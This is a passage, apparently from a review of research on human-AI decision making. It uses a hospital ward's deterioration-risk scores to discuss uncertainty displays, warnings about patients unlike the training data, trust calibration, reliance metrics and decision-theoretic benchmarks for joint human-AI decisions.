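One method for yes-or-no events is the probability wheel, a circle with two sectors that the user can resize. The nurse can size the red sector to match her estimate of the risk. Alternatively, she can imagine two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the patient deteriorates, and the second if a spin of the wheel lands on red. She adjusts the red sector until she has no preference between the bets. If it then covers 35% of the wheel, her probability is 35%. The tool should also offer "I don't know" as an answer, because people without that option may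 choose 50% instead.

It is better to ask people for a quantity's values at chosen probabilities than for its mean and variance, which they judge poorly. Suppose the nurse thinks a patient's systolic pressure in six hours is equally likely to be above or below 120, with a one-in-four chance of falling below 110 and the same chance of exceeding 130. A normal distribution with these quartiles has a standard deviation of about 15 and implies a 5% chance of a pressure below 96. If the nurse thinks the pressure has a 5% chance of falling below 80, the normal distribution does not describe her beliefs. To allow such checks, specialists recommend asking more questions than the calculation needs.

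The exchange becomes two-way when the tool uses her answer and shows her the result. Piccolotto and colleagues describe a flood simulator in which the user marks where a barrier might break and how unsure she is of the location. The software draws many possible locations, simulates a flood from each and shows the potential impact. On the ward, suppose a patient with a score of 30% looks calm, and the nurse thinks calmness is half as likely in someone about to deteriorate as in someone who is not. The tool halves the odds from 3:7 to 1.5:7, which gives about 18%, just below the threshold for calling. This works only if the score does not already account for the patient's calmness. Without this exchange, the nurse could still ignore the 30%, but nobody could later tell whether she knew something more or had misread the screen.

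The exchange can introduce errors too. People may adjust a curve until it looks good enough, even if it does not match what they believe. Estimates also tend to stay close to any starting value, and MacEachren notes that this happens even when that value is random. To get an independent opinion, a tool should therefore collect it before showing its own forecast. In formal elicitation, a trained interviewer points out contradictions and extreme answers. This effort is reasonable for a food-safety decision that affects a whole continent, but a nurse with a full ward has time for one or two questions.

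Users may also need to tell the tool what they are trying to achieve. *DARE*, by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, considers decisions whose goals and criteria change along the way, such as a city's vaccination strategy during a pandemic. It proposes that people and models express, test and refine the criteria together. The ward needs only a control that lets the nurse set the current cost of a call.

### Overload and guidance

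All these features give the user more to read and operate. In the scheduling study, participants made 44 comments about the uncertainty display and its explanation, of which 23 were negative and five positive. One participant complained of "far too much information". Sacha and colleagues accept that too much detail could confuse or mislead people, and that some users need a quick answer. They also advise against pop-up warnings, because frequent warnings can have the opposite of their intended effect, and prefer to let people review their analysis afterwards. A later review suits a criminal investigation better than a hospital ward, where the decision cannot wait.

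Another response to overload is guidance, in which the software predicts what the user may need next and suggests it, so that she has less to search through. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) tested this with members of the public, who had up to ten minutes to find posts about illness among 2,000 social media posts on a city map. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. Once a participant had tagged three posts, the system suggested ten more and updated the suggestions after every new tag. The suggestions appeared as plain dots, or with a confidence percentage, a keyword or both. A control group received no suggestions.

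The analysis covered 392 people. Those with suggestions tagged more relevant posts and found a wider range of symptoms (a median of 16, compared with 14 in the control group). They used the suggestions more in the hard version, even though the suggestions were less accurate there. They rarely accepted irrelevant ones (3% of accepted suggestions in the hard version and 1.5% in the easy one). Showing the system's confidence did not significantly change how much people used the suggestions, how often they accepted irrelevant ones or how much they trusted the system. With only about 40 people in each version, the study could have missed small effects.

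This is good evidence that guidance helps people who have too much data to search. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the system suggested posts that were likely to be relevant rather than cases that needed to be checked again. Guidance also does not make a shaded band easier to read. The objection therefore still counts against screens that show every kind of uncertainty at once.

A tool can reduce the load further by checking which uncertainties could change the decision. For the patient with the missing blood test, the possible scores of 10% and 60% are on opposite sides of the nurse's threshold, so the screen should show her that the result matters. If the possible scores were 40% and 60%, she should call either way, and the missing test could stay in the details that appear when she clicks.

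## Warning users about uncertainty the system cannot estimate

A tool can check whether a missing blood test matters because the software records that the result is missing. Patient B, the kidney patient with a score of 5%, has a complete record, yet 40% of kidney patients with that score deteriorate. A tool could vary each of B's measurements and rerun the model, but the model has learned nothing from the kidney ward. A warning about B therefore has to rest on other evidence, which can come from B's distance to the training data, the system's past results, a description of the data, other models, or colleagues who know kidney patients.

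### Distance from the training data

Software can measure how unusual a patient is without knowing the outcome. It divides each measurement by its standard deviation to put pulse and blood chemistry on the same scale, and finds the most similar patient in the training data. Suppose B differs from that patient by 0.5 standard deviations in pulse and by 4 in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The distance is √(0.5² + 4²), or about 4. If 99% of held-out patients are within 1.5 of their nearest training record, B is far outside the usual range, and the screen can display "unlike the patients this system learned from" beside the 5%.

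A simpler check warns users when any single measurement is outside the range of the training data, but it misses unusual combinations. If the training data contain young patients with healthy kidneys and old patients with failing ones, a 25-year-old with kidney failure triggers no warning, because the patient's age and creatinine level are each within range.

The nurse may also want to know why a patient counts as unusual. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) presents an interface where the user picks an image that an algorithm has marked as a likely outlier and sees similar images. The ward's screen could show B beside the five nearest training patients, and the nurse would notice that none of them had kidney disease.

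Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned a measure of unfamiliarity into a "confidence score" for users of health applications. In their online study, participants trusted predictions with a high score and were more willing to base a medical decision on them, and less willing when the score was low. A designer would want users to be cautious about low scores, but their trust in high scores is risky because a high score means only that the input looks familiar, and a model can be wrong about familiar inputs. "Similar to past patients" would be a more accurate label than "confidence".

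Distance gives no warning when the relevant difference is not in the data. If the ward's system does not record creatinine, B's distance is only 0.5. Distance also misses changes in what the measurements mean. If a new drug slows the pulse of patients who are about to deteriorate, their measurements may look ordinary. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and notes that this is the only kind of distribution shift anyone can identify without outcomes.

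False alarms also affect whether a warning justifies a call. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 5%. Ten are kidney patients like B, with a real risk of 40%, and the score is right for the other 90. A distance warning flags eight of the kidney patients. If it also flags five of the others, the average risk among flagged patients is about 27%, and the nurse should call about all of them. If it flags 20 of the others, the average risk is 15%, and the flag alone no longer justifies a call. The flag alone is enough only if it includes no more than ten of the 90.

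### The record on similar cases

A hospital can also choose a group of similar patients, such as kidney patients with scores below 10%, and count how many deteriorated. The screen could show ten small figures, four of them coloured, with the line "4 of the last 10 such patients deteriorated". With only ten patients, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%, but even the lower end is more than twice the score of 5%.

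*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes showing people how a system performs on subgroups, because people often rely on AI predictions too much or too little. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag) proposes teaching people when to rely on the system before they use it. They work through selected cases and, with help, draw general lessons from them. A new nurse's training could include the case of a kidney patient who deteriorated after a score of 5%.

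An overall accuracy figure is no substitute for a warning about uncertainty the system cannot estimate. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* examined the accuracy a developer states and the accuracy people observe in use, both of which can affect trust. Neither figure necessarily holds for an unfamiliar group, and *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that users commonly have to deal with data from unknown distributions.

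There is no record to consult for the first kidney patient. Grouping patients too broadly also hides the problem, as the calibration table did. The nurses' actions can distort the record too, because calling a doctor prevents deterioration. If experienced kidney nurses ignore the low scores and call early, few of their patients deteriorate and the 5% score looks correct. To avoid this, staff would have to record what the doctor found after each call, as well as whether the patient deteriorated.

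### A statement of what the data cover

Developers can list the hospitals, wards, dates and age groups in their training data, and the software can compare each patient with the list. For B, the screen would show "no kidney-ward patients in the training data". This check works from the first kidney-ward patient and doesn't require data on patient outcomes.

A gap in coverage does not always cause errors. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, looked for ways to divide criminal defendants into a group for training a model and an unfamiliar group for testing it. The model's accuracy differed by only 1% between the two groups when they divided defendants by gender, but it was about 10 percentage points lower for the unfamiliar group when they divided them by age. A screen that reported every gap would therefore produce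 many unimportant warnings, and the important ones can be identified only from outcomes.

A coverage statement also misses differences that nobody thought to list, such as a new brand of heart monitor. A group can also be in the data but be too small for the model to learn from, so "12 of 40,000 training patients were on a kidney ward" is more useful than a tick beside "kidney ward".

### Disagreement between independently built models

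The members of an ensemble are usually trained on the same data, so they can all fail on the same cases. Models from separate teams are less likely to do so. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* uses 35 forecasts from research groups that used different input data and made different assumptions about measures against the disease. One of its displays shows all 35 forecasts, and another shows only their average, which hides the disagreement.

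On the ward, a second system from a hospital with many kidney patients might give B a risk of 45%. The screen should show both scores and where each comes from. If the nurse trusts them equally, her estimate is 25%, which is enough for a call. If she knows that only the second system learned from kidney patients, she should give it more weight.

Disagreement can also warn of a problem across a whole group of cases. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* builds an ensemble that can decline to predict, and tests for a shift using how often the ensemble declines and the entropy of its predictions. This test could alert the hospital to a change in its mix of patients, but the nurse would still not know that patient B was affected.

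Separate teams may still use the same public dataset or leave out the same patients. If neither system was trained on data from kidney patients, both may give B about 5%, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### The judgement of people who know the setting

A specialist who knows that kidney patients deteriorate differently can rate the system's forecasts for them as "low confidence". Weather forecasters and climate scientists already use ratings of this kind. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) tested whether the public can combine a rating with a probability forecast. Participants made hypothetical decisions about emergency aid for alpaca farmers in Peru, using quantile dotplots of the coming night's lowest temperature, some with a statement of the forecaster's confidence. They made more conservative judgements when the forecaster was less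 sure. In a second study, participants were also more conservative when the forecast itself was more spread out. The researchers recommend showing such ratings alongside quantified uncertainty whenever possible.

Fygenson and colleagues repeated the test in their three power-line experiments of 2026, with more than 900 participants and forecasts that change over time. In the first, 296 people each made 36 decisions, with no rating, a low rating or a high rating. They earned 5 cents for a correct choice, paid 2 cents for switching off, and lost 10 cents if they left the power on and the wind passed the danger level. Under these rules, switching off is the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind exceeds 35%. The last column below is calculated from the same rules.

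| Chance of dangerous wind | Better choice | Effect of a "low confidence" rating | Average cost of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Leave on | More people switched off | 2 cents |
| 50% | Switch off | Fewer people switched off | 3 cents |
| 75% | Switch off | Fewer people switched off | 8 cents |

The experiment confirms that people use such a rating, but the pattern differs from the earlier one. Participants became more cautious only when the risk was below the threshold, and less willing to act when it was above. The outcomes that determined their pay followed the displayed probabilities, so the rating moved people towards the worse choice at all three levels. Participants could reasonably have thought the rating mattered, and Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much a low rating ought to change a decision. The results therefore do not show that ratings improve decisions.

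A high rating made little difference except when the chance of dangerous wind was 95%, and in the later experiments a medium rating had no consistent effect of its own. A designer could therefore show a rating only when confidence is low.

The second and third experiments compared text with symbols below the chart and with changes to the forecast itself. Most versions worked about as well as text, but transparent symbols and a dark "fog" around the forecast made the difference between low and high ratings larger when the risk was below the threshold and smaller when it was above. Participants strongly associated red, yellow and green with danger, so a nurse on the ward might take a red "low confidence" mark to mean high risk. This would happen to help B, but it would also lead to calls about low-risk patients whose scores are merely unreliable.

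An expert's rating depends on what the expert knows. If no kidney specialist has examined the system, B's score will have the same rating as everyone else's.

### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Two research groups studied how people use models under distribution shift in 2021. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, examined people's reliance on models under covariate shift, and Liu, Lai and Tan ran large experiments on three tasks. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. The models had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, or from biographies of at least 281 characters. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked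 without any AI help, which gives a comparison of people and model on their own:

| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Someone who relied on the first model's 68.4% accuracy figure would have overestimated its accuracy for younger defendants by 13 percentage points. With AI help, people did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases, they came closer to the model's performance but never did significantly better, so its weakness did not produce complementarity.

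In the first task, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often on unfamiliar cases, particularly when its predictions were wrong. Agreement also fell in the groups that could not see the model's predictions while deciding, so the drop is weak evidence that people noticed the model was performing poorly. For professions, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because very short biographies left people less sure of their own answers.

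Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, they found the help more useful than participants with a fixed explanation did, but their decisions were no more accurate and they followed wrong predictions just as often. Liu and colleagues chose the unfamiliar cases to maximise the drop in the models' accuracy, so the drop may be larger than usual. None of their six conditions included a warning that a case was unlike the training data.

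DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested such a warning more recently in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Participants adjusted an AI system's numerical predictions for ordinary cases, cases unlike the training data, or both. If the best correction is 2 points for ordinary cases and 20 for unusual ones, someone who adds 11 points to every prediction is wrong by 9 each time. Participants who faced both kinds of case made this sort of mistake, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who faced only one kind.

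In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, an endorsement on ordinary cases by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If the two experiments can be combined, the average distance is 10 points for people who see one kind of case and 24 to 28 points for people who see both. Using both messages reduces the larger distance to 12 to 14 points. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

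The best evidence here that warnings about particular cases help comes from online experiments in which the messages depended on values in the data. If the ward's system doesn't record creatinine, patient B's data look ordinary and B gets an endorsement, which is worse than no message. A hospital should therefore be more careful with endorsements than with warnings.

### Trust when reliability changes

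Suppose the model is right in 90% of a nurse's first 100 cases. The mix of patients then changes, and the model is right in only 60% of the next 20. If she gives every case equal weight, she will estimate its accuracy at 85%. A new colleague who saw only the last ten cases before the change, nine of which the model got right, and the same 20 after it will estimate 70%. The more experienced nurse's estimate is further from the current 60% because it includes more outdated cases.

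Research on trust describes a similar lag. In the position paper *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues summarise three common findings. People's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, failures change trust more than successes do, and these changes become smaller with experience. Most of the studies behind these findings used systems with constant reliability, so they provide only indirect evidence about systems that get better or worse. Still, the findings suggest that a nurse may react quickly to a visible failure and then take a long time to trust the system again after developers have repaired it.

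A running track record could shorten the lag if it covered only recent cases. But when the true accuracy is 60%, a figure based on the last 50 cases has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a change of a few points could be chance. The hospital should also restart the record after a known change, such as a new version of the model. Marusich and colleagues cite recent work in which people adjusted their trust faster when they received a cue that they were relying on a system too much or too little.

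A questionnaire may not reveal whether such warnings work. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to increase the trust people reported without a matching change in their behaviour. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses have adapted should therefore examine their decisions as well as their questionnaire answers.

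### Whether a general warning helps

A hospital could put the same notice on every patient's screen: "This system can be wrong about unfamiliar patients." The notice could remind people not to treat a score as settled, and it could cover failures nobody has found yet. But it may also lead people to discount good advice along with bad.

Consider again the 100 patients with a score of 5%, of whom ten are kidney patients:

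| Warning | Nurse's response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Calls about nobody | 42.5 |
| Same notice for all 100 | Ignores it | 42.5 |
| Same notice for all 100 | Calls about half, at random | 71.25 |
| Same notice for all 100 | Calls about everyone | 100 |
| Only on the ten kidney patients | Calls about those ten | 32.5 |

The average risk across the 100 patients is 8.5%, well below the 20% threshold. If the nurse can't tell which patients the notice is about, her best response is to carry on as before, so the notice can only do harm. The experimental results support this conclusion. Participants who corrected ordinary and unusual predictions too similarly needed help telling the two apart, which a general notice does not provide. In the power-line experiments, a low rating made participants less decisive both above and below the threshold.

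The critics are right about notices like this one, but some warnings are useful even when they appear on every screen. "Not tested on kidney patients" helps if the nurse knows who the kidney patients are. A general warning is also appropriate when the problem affects everyone, such as when a model from a university hospital overestimates risk throughout a regional hospital. Users are then right to rely less on all its scores until somebody recalibrates it.

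DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did not report comparing their warnings with a general notice, so the size of the advantage is unknown. For B, the hospital can at least name the group and say what to do: "Score unreliable for kidney patients. Assess without it."

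## How to measure the quality of a joint decision

A hospital that adds scores or warnings to a screen needs to find out whether its nurses now make better decisions. The nurses' own answers are a weak guide even to how much they rely on the AI system, although asking them is the easiest method. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed the AI system's advice more often (r = 0.43), but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Following advice more often also improves decisions only if the advice is good.

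### Agreement, accuracy and cost

Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they can rank decisions in the wrong order. Suppose one nurse follows the plain screen for all 100 patients on the ward, and her expected loss is 70 units. A colleague also calls about the 30 patients in the middle group. She agrees with the screen for only 70 patients, but her expected loss is lower, at 55 units.

Accuracy is a more common measure. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It can mislead too, as the best policy for each kind of screen shows:

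| Information | Best policy | Expected loss | Decisions that match the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never call | 19 × 5 = 95 | 81% |
| Flag only | Call about the 10 flagged patients | 10 + 12 × 5 = 70 | 85% |
| Full scores | Call about the 40 patients at 30% or 70% | 40 + 3 × 5 = 55 | 73% |

The policy with the lowest loss is also the least accurate, because accuracy treats a needless call and a missed deterioration as equally bad.

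Some test questions cannot show the benefit of an uncertainty display. Hullman's *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* gives the example of a traveller who wants to know which of two buses will come first. She can choose using only the two expected arrival times, so even an excellent display of their uncertainty is unlikely to help.

### The ideal decision maker

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare people with an imaginary decision maker who always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. She knows the loss from each action under each outcome, and how often each possible display occurs with each outcome. The researchers calculate her expected loss with and without the display. Without it, she must rely on the overall rate of each outcome. The difference between the two losses is the value of the information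 in the display.

On the ward, the ideal decision maker without a display knows that 19% of patients deteriorate. Her loss is 100 if she calls about every patient and 95 if she calls about none, so she never calls. The flag reduces her loss to 70 and the full scores reduce it to 55, so the flag is worth 25 units and the scores are worth 40.

Now suppose that real nurses who see the scores incur a loss of 64. They capture this share of the available value:

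(95 − 64) / (95 − 55) = 31 / 40, or about 78%

A nurse who never looked at the screen and never called would have a loss of 95, so only a loss below 95 is evidence that the nurses got something useful from the display. Some researchers compare participants with random guessing instead, but this is a weaker baseline because calling about a random half of the patients gives a loss of 97.5.

Researchers can also use this calculation to find a weak experiment before they run it. In an example by Wu and colleagues, participants decide whether to salt a car park before a possible frost. They earn $1 for each decision, minus one cent for each penalty point. Someone who ignored the forecast and never salted would earn 92 cents on average, and someone who used it perfectly would earn 94.3 cents. With only 2.3 cents per decision to gain from the forecast, participants might not bother to read the chart,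 and poor results would be weak evidence against the chart.

### Poor displays and poor use of them

The benchmark distinguishes losses caused by a display that carries too little information from losses caused by a user who makes poor use of it. Suppose the nurses on another ward have the plain screen and incur a loss of 74, which is 19 units more than the ideal decision maker would lose with the full scores. The flag's missing information accounts for 15 of these units, and the nurses' use of the flag accounts for the other 4. Training could reduce their loss by at most those 4 units. On the ward with full scores, the nurses lose 9 units more than the ideal decision maker, all because of how they use the scores.

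The same 9 units can come from calling too rarely or too often. The nurses might call about all ten patients at 70% but only 12 of the 30 patients at 30%. Or they might call about all 40 of these patients and also about 12 patients at 5%. Both patterns total 64 units.

Asking nurses for their own estimates helps diagnose their errors in more detail. One nurse might halve every score in her head, so that 30% becomes 15% and she does not call. Another might be unable to tell the 5% and 30% groups apart and put both at 13%. Each would call only about the patients at 70%, for a loss of 70. However, the first nurse's estimates still distinguish all three groups, so an ideal adviser who knew her habit could use them to reduce the loss to 55. The second nurse's estimates lack the information needed to do this.

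Wu and colleagues call the first nurse's problem optimisation loss and the second's belief loss. A line on the screen at the 20% threshold might help the first nurse, while the second needs a display that makes the groups easier to tell apart. A researcher who recorded only whether the nurses called could not distinguish the two problems.

Researchers who use this method can mistake a model's errors for users' errors, because the ideal decision maker knows the true frequencies. If only 15% of the patients with a score of 30% deteriorate, a nurse who trusts the score incurs a total loss of 55, while the ideal decision maker does not call about these patients and loses 47.5. Researchers would then attribute the difference of 7.5 units to poor use of the display, although the model's inaccurate estimate caused it. They can avoid this by adding a second benchmark, the loss of a decision maker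 who treats the scores as correct.

### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues adapt the benchmark to AI advice. The person first decides alone, and the ideal decision maker then chooses between that decision and the AI's recommendation. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.

Suppose the system flags 20 patients the nurse would not have called about. Ten flags come from a new blood test, and 40% of those patients deteriorate. The other ten come from a loose sensor, and 10% of those patients deteriorate. The screen shows the source of each flag, so the nurse could tell the two kinds of flag apart.

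| Response to the 20 flags | Share followed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only the ten blood-test flags (ideal) | 50% | 15 |
| Follow all | 100% | 20 |
| Follow none | 0% | 25 |
| Nurse 1: follow five of each kind | 50% | 22.5 |
| Nurse 2: follow nine blood-test and five sensor flags | 70% | 18.5 |

The baseline is 20 and the ideal is 15, so the most that nurse and system can gain by working together is 5 units. Guo and colleagues split each nurse's excess loss into two parts and divide both by this maximum gain:

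Reliance loss = (M − 15) / 5

Discrimination loss = (L − M) / 5

L is the nurse's actual loss, and M is the lowest loss she could have had while following the same share of flags. Nurse 1 follows the right share, so her M is 15 and her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is 1.5 because she follows the wrong flags. Nurse 2 overrelies. She follows 14 flags, so her M is 17, which gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.3. She still does better than Nurse 1 and either fixed policy.

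Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even the ideal decision maker gained little from the participants' judgements, which made the experiment a poor test of complementarity.

In another study, Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law-school admission test and kept the AI's accuracy close to the participants' own. People with AI help did better than people or AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI too much, as the researchers had suspected, but this explained little of the shortfall. Most of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, which telling people to trust the AI less would not have corrected.

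This reanalysis's main estimates of what participants could have achieved are probably too high, because the ideal decision maker in effect knew the answer to each case. A more cautious calculation, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

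Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person switches to the right answer) / (cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person keeps the right answer) / (cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

These ratios improve on a simple agreement rate because they leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. They also show whether someone fails by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. But researchers have to ask for a decision before showing the advice, which may not match how people work.

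Both ratios usually depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, so they share the main weakness of the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose the nurse first decides not to call about the 30 patients in the middle group, nine of whom will deteriorate, but then follows the system's advice to call about them all. Her relative AI reliance is 9/9, or 100%, but her relative self-reliance is 0/21, the worst possible score.

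The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The ratios don't include how often each situation occurs or how serious each error is, so they can't show whether such a trade-off is worthwhile.

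A single combined rate of appropriate responses can also rise just because people follow the AI more often, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and people follow it half the time, whether or not it is right, they respond appropriately in 50% of cases. If they follow it 60% of the time, still without telling good advice from bad, the rate rises to 56%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

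### Experiments without a defined decision

A benchmark is fair only if participants could have reached it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments fail this test. They describe an imaginary study in which participants decide whether to book flights and lose 50 cents for each mistake. An AI predicts delays, and participants see its overall accuracy and its "confidence" in each prediction. But the researchers do not tell them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means.

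In this study, participants who also see explanations accept more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay, so the study has no correct level of reliance to judge participants against.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information to find the best response in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Some of the others were too vague to judge. Only seven of the 39 clearly paid participants by the same scoring rule used to evaluate them.

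Hullman and colleagues say that researchers can conclude participants were biased or irrational only if the participants knew the possible actions and outcomes, the scoring rule, and enough about the data to work out the probabilities. Studies that don't meet this condition can still be useful. If researchers assign displays at random and one group is more accurate, the display probably caused the difference.

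Critics can reply that real decisions seldom come with this information. Even Kale (2025), one of the three researchers behind the criticism, notes in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* that people are often unsure of the costs and benefits of their actions. Cibulski and Bruckner (2025), in *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design*, go further and write that most decisions have no formal definition of correctness, and that people form their preferences while choosing. For example, a car buyer who discovers better warranties may decide to spend more. This would count as an inconsistency under a benchmark with fixed preferences.

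Hullman and colleagues answer that vague instructions do not recreate the variety of real values, but add confusion about what the experimenter wants. This seems right for any study that claims to have found errors, but it does not make the results of a tidy experiment apply to a hospital. Kale proposes first finding out what people really stand to lose. The 2018 bus experiment did this by surveying travellers before setting the payoffs.

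The ward could likewise calculate the value of its display for several possible losses per call. If each call counts as a loss of 1 unit, the full scores save 15 units more than the flag. If each call counts as 2, the best policy with either display is to call only about the patients at 70%, for a total loss of 80, so the full scores add nothing. Unknown probabilities are harder to handle. If nobody knows how often kidney patients deteriorate, a survey of staff can't provide a reliable benchmark for them.

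### When complementarity is possible

A loss of 55 is the best result for someone who knows only what is on the screen. To do better, the nurse needs something the score does not include, such as an observation the system lacks or a better reading of the same records. If her judgement adds no information to a well-calibrated score, the two together can do no better than the system could alone.

Suppose half the patients in each risk group look unwell. In the 5% and 70% groups, appearance is unrelated to the outcome. In the 30% group, half of those who look unwell deteriorate, compared with 10% of those who look well.

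| Decision based on | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Appearance only | 82.5 |
| Score only | 55 |
| Both, used perfectly | 47.5 |
| Both, but calling about every patient who looks unwell | 70 |

The nurse does much worse than the system when she works alone, but her knowledge could still save 7.5 units by avoiding unnecessary calls to the 15 middle-group patients who look well. In the last row, she makes that saving but also calls about 30 low-risk patients who look unwell, and the result is worse than the system's. Complementarity is possible when the person has information the system lacks, but the person also needs a good rule for combining that information with the score.

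Calibrated scores do not guarantee that she can find such a rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They show that the best policy can require a person to trust some predictions with lower confidence more than others with higher confidence. Even a rational person is unlikely to discover such a policy. A new set of 80 patients, all with calibrated scores, shows how this can happen:

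| Score | Nurse worried | Nurse not worried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 of 10 deteriorate (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| 25% | 3 of 20 (15%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

When the nurse is worried, she should call about patients with a score of 15% but not about those with a score of 25%. One possible reason is that patients who look ill and have high scores are already receiving treatment that the system does not record. Following this odd rule for the 30 patients she is worried about gives a total loss of 25 units. If she is at least as willing to call at 25% as at 15%, the loss is 30 units or more.

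The two researchers propose aligning confidence values with the person's own confidence. On the ward, this means the real risk should never fall when the score and the nurse's worry both stay the same or rise. The researchers prove that with alignment, there is a best policy in which trust never falls as the confidence value rises. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. Before showing nurses the score, the ward would have to record whether they were worried, and then collect enough outcomes for both the worried and unworried groups.

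### How often people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved on that better performer when it was the person, but not when it was the AI, where the combination did worse.

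In the same analysis, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), so this finding does not mean that AI help made people worse. Both patterns can occur together in the ward. If nurses alone lose 82.5 units, the system alone loses 55 and nurses with the scores lose 64, the scores help the nurses, but the resulting decisions are still worse than the system's own.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published a follow-up in October 2026 that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison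 was exploratory and other differences between the studies could explain it.

Nearly all the studies in the follow-up are new, so the pattern is not specific to older systems. But the two analyses share authors and a statistical method, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The less favourable figure is also based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Using the higher-scoring party in each experiment as the standard is also slightly demanding, since that party's score may be partly due to luck.

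The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Many participants in this field are online workers who may know little about a case beyond what is on the screen, as with the hotel reviews, while a nurse at the bedside may know more. To test whether her knowledge helps, the hospital could record her decision before she sees the score, then compare the losses of the nurse, the system and the two together on the same patients.

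## What experiments show about confidence displays, trust and reliance

The most direct way to test a display is to show some people an AI system's prediction alone and others the same prediction with its uncertainty. Researchers can then compare how much the groups trust the system, how often they follow it and how often they decide correctly. A display can change one of these measures without changing the others.

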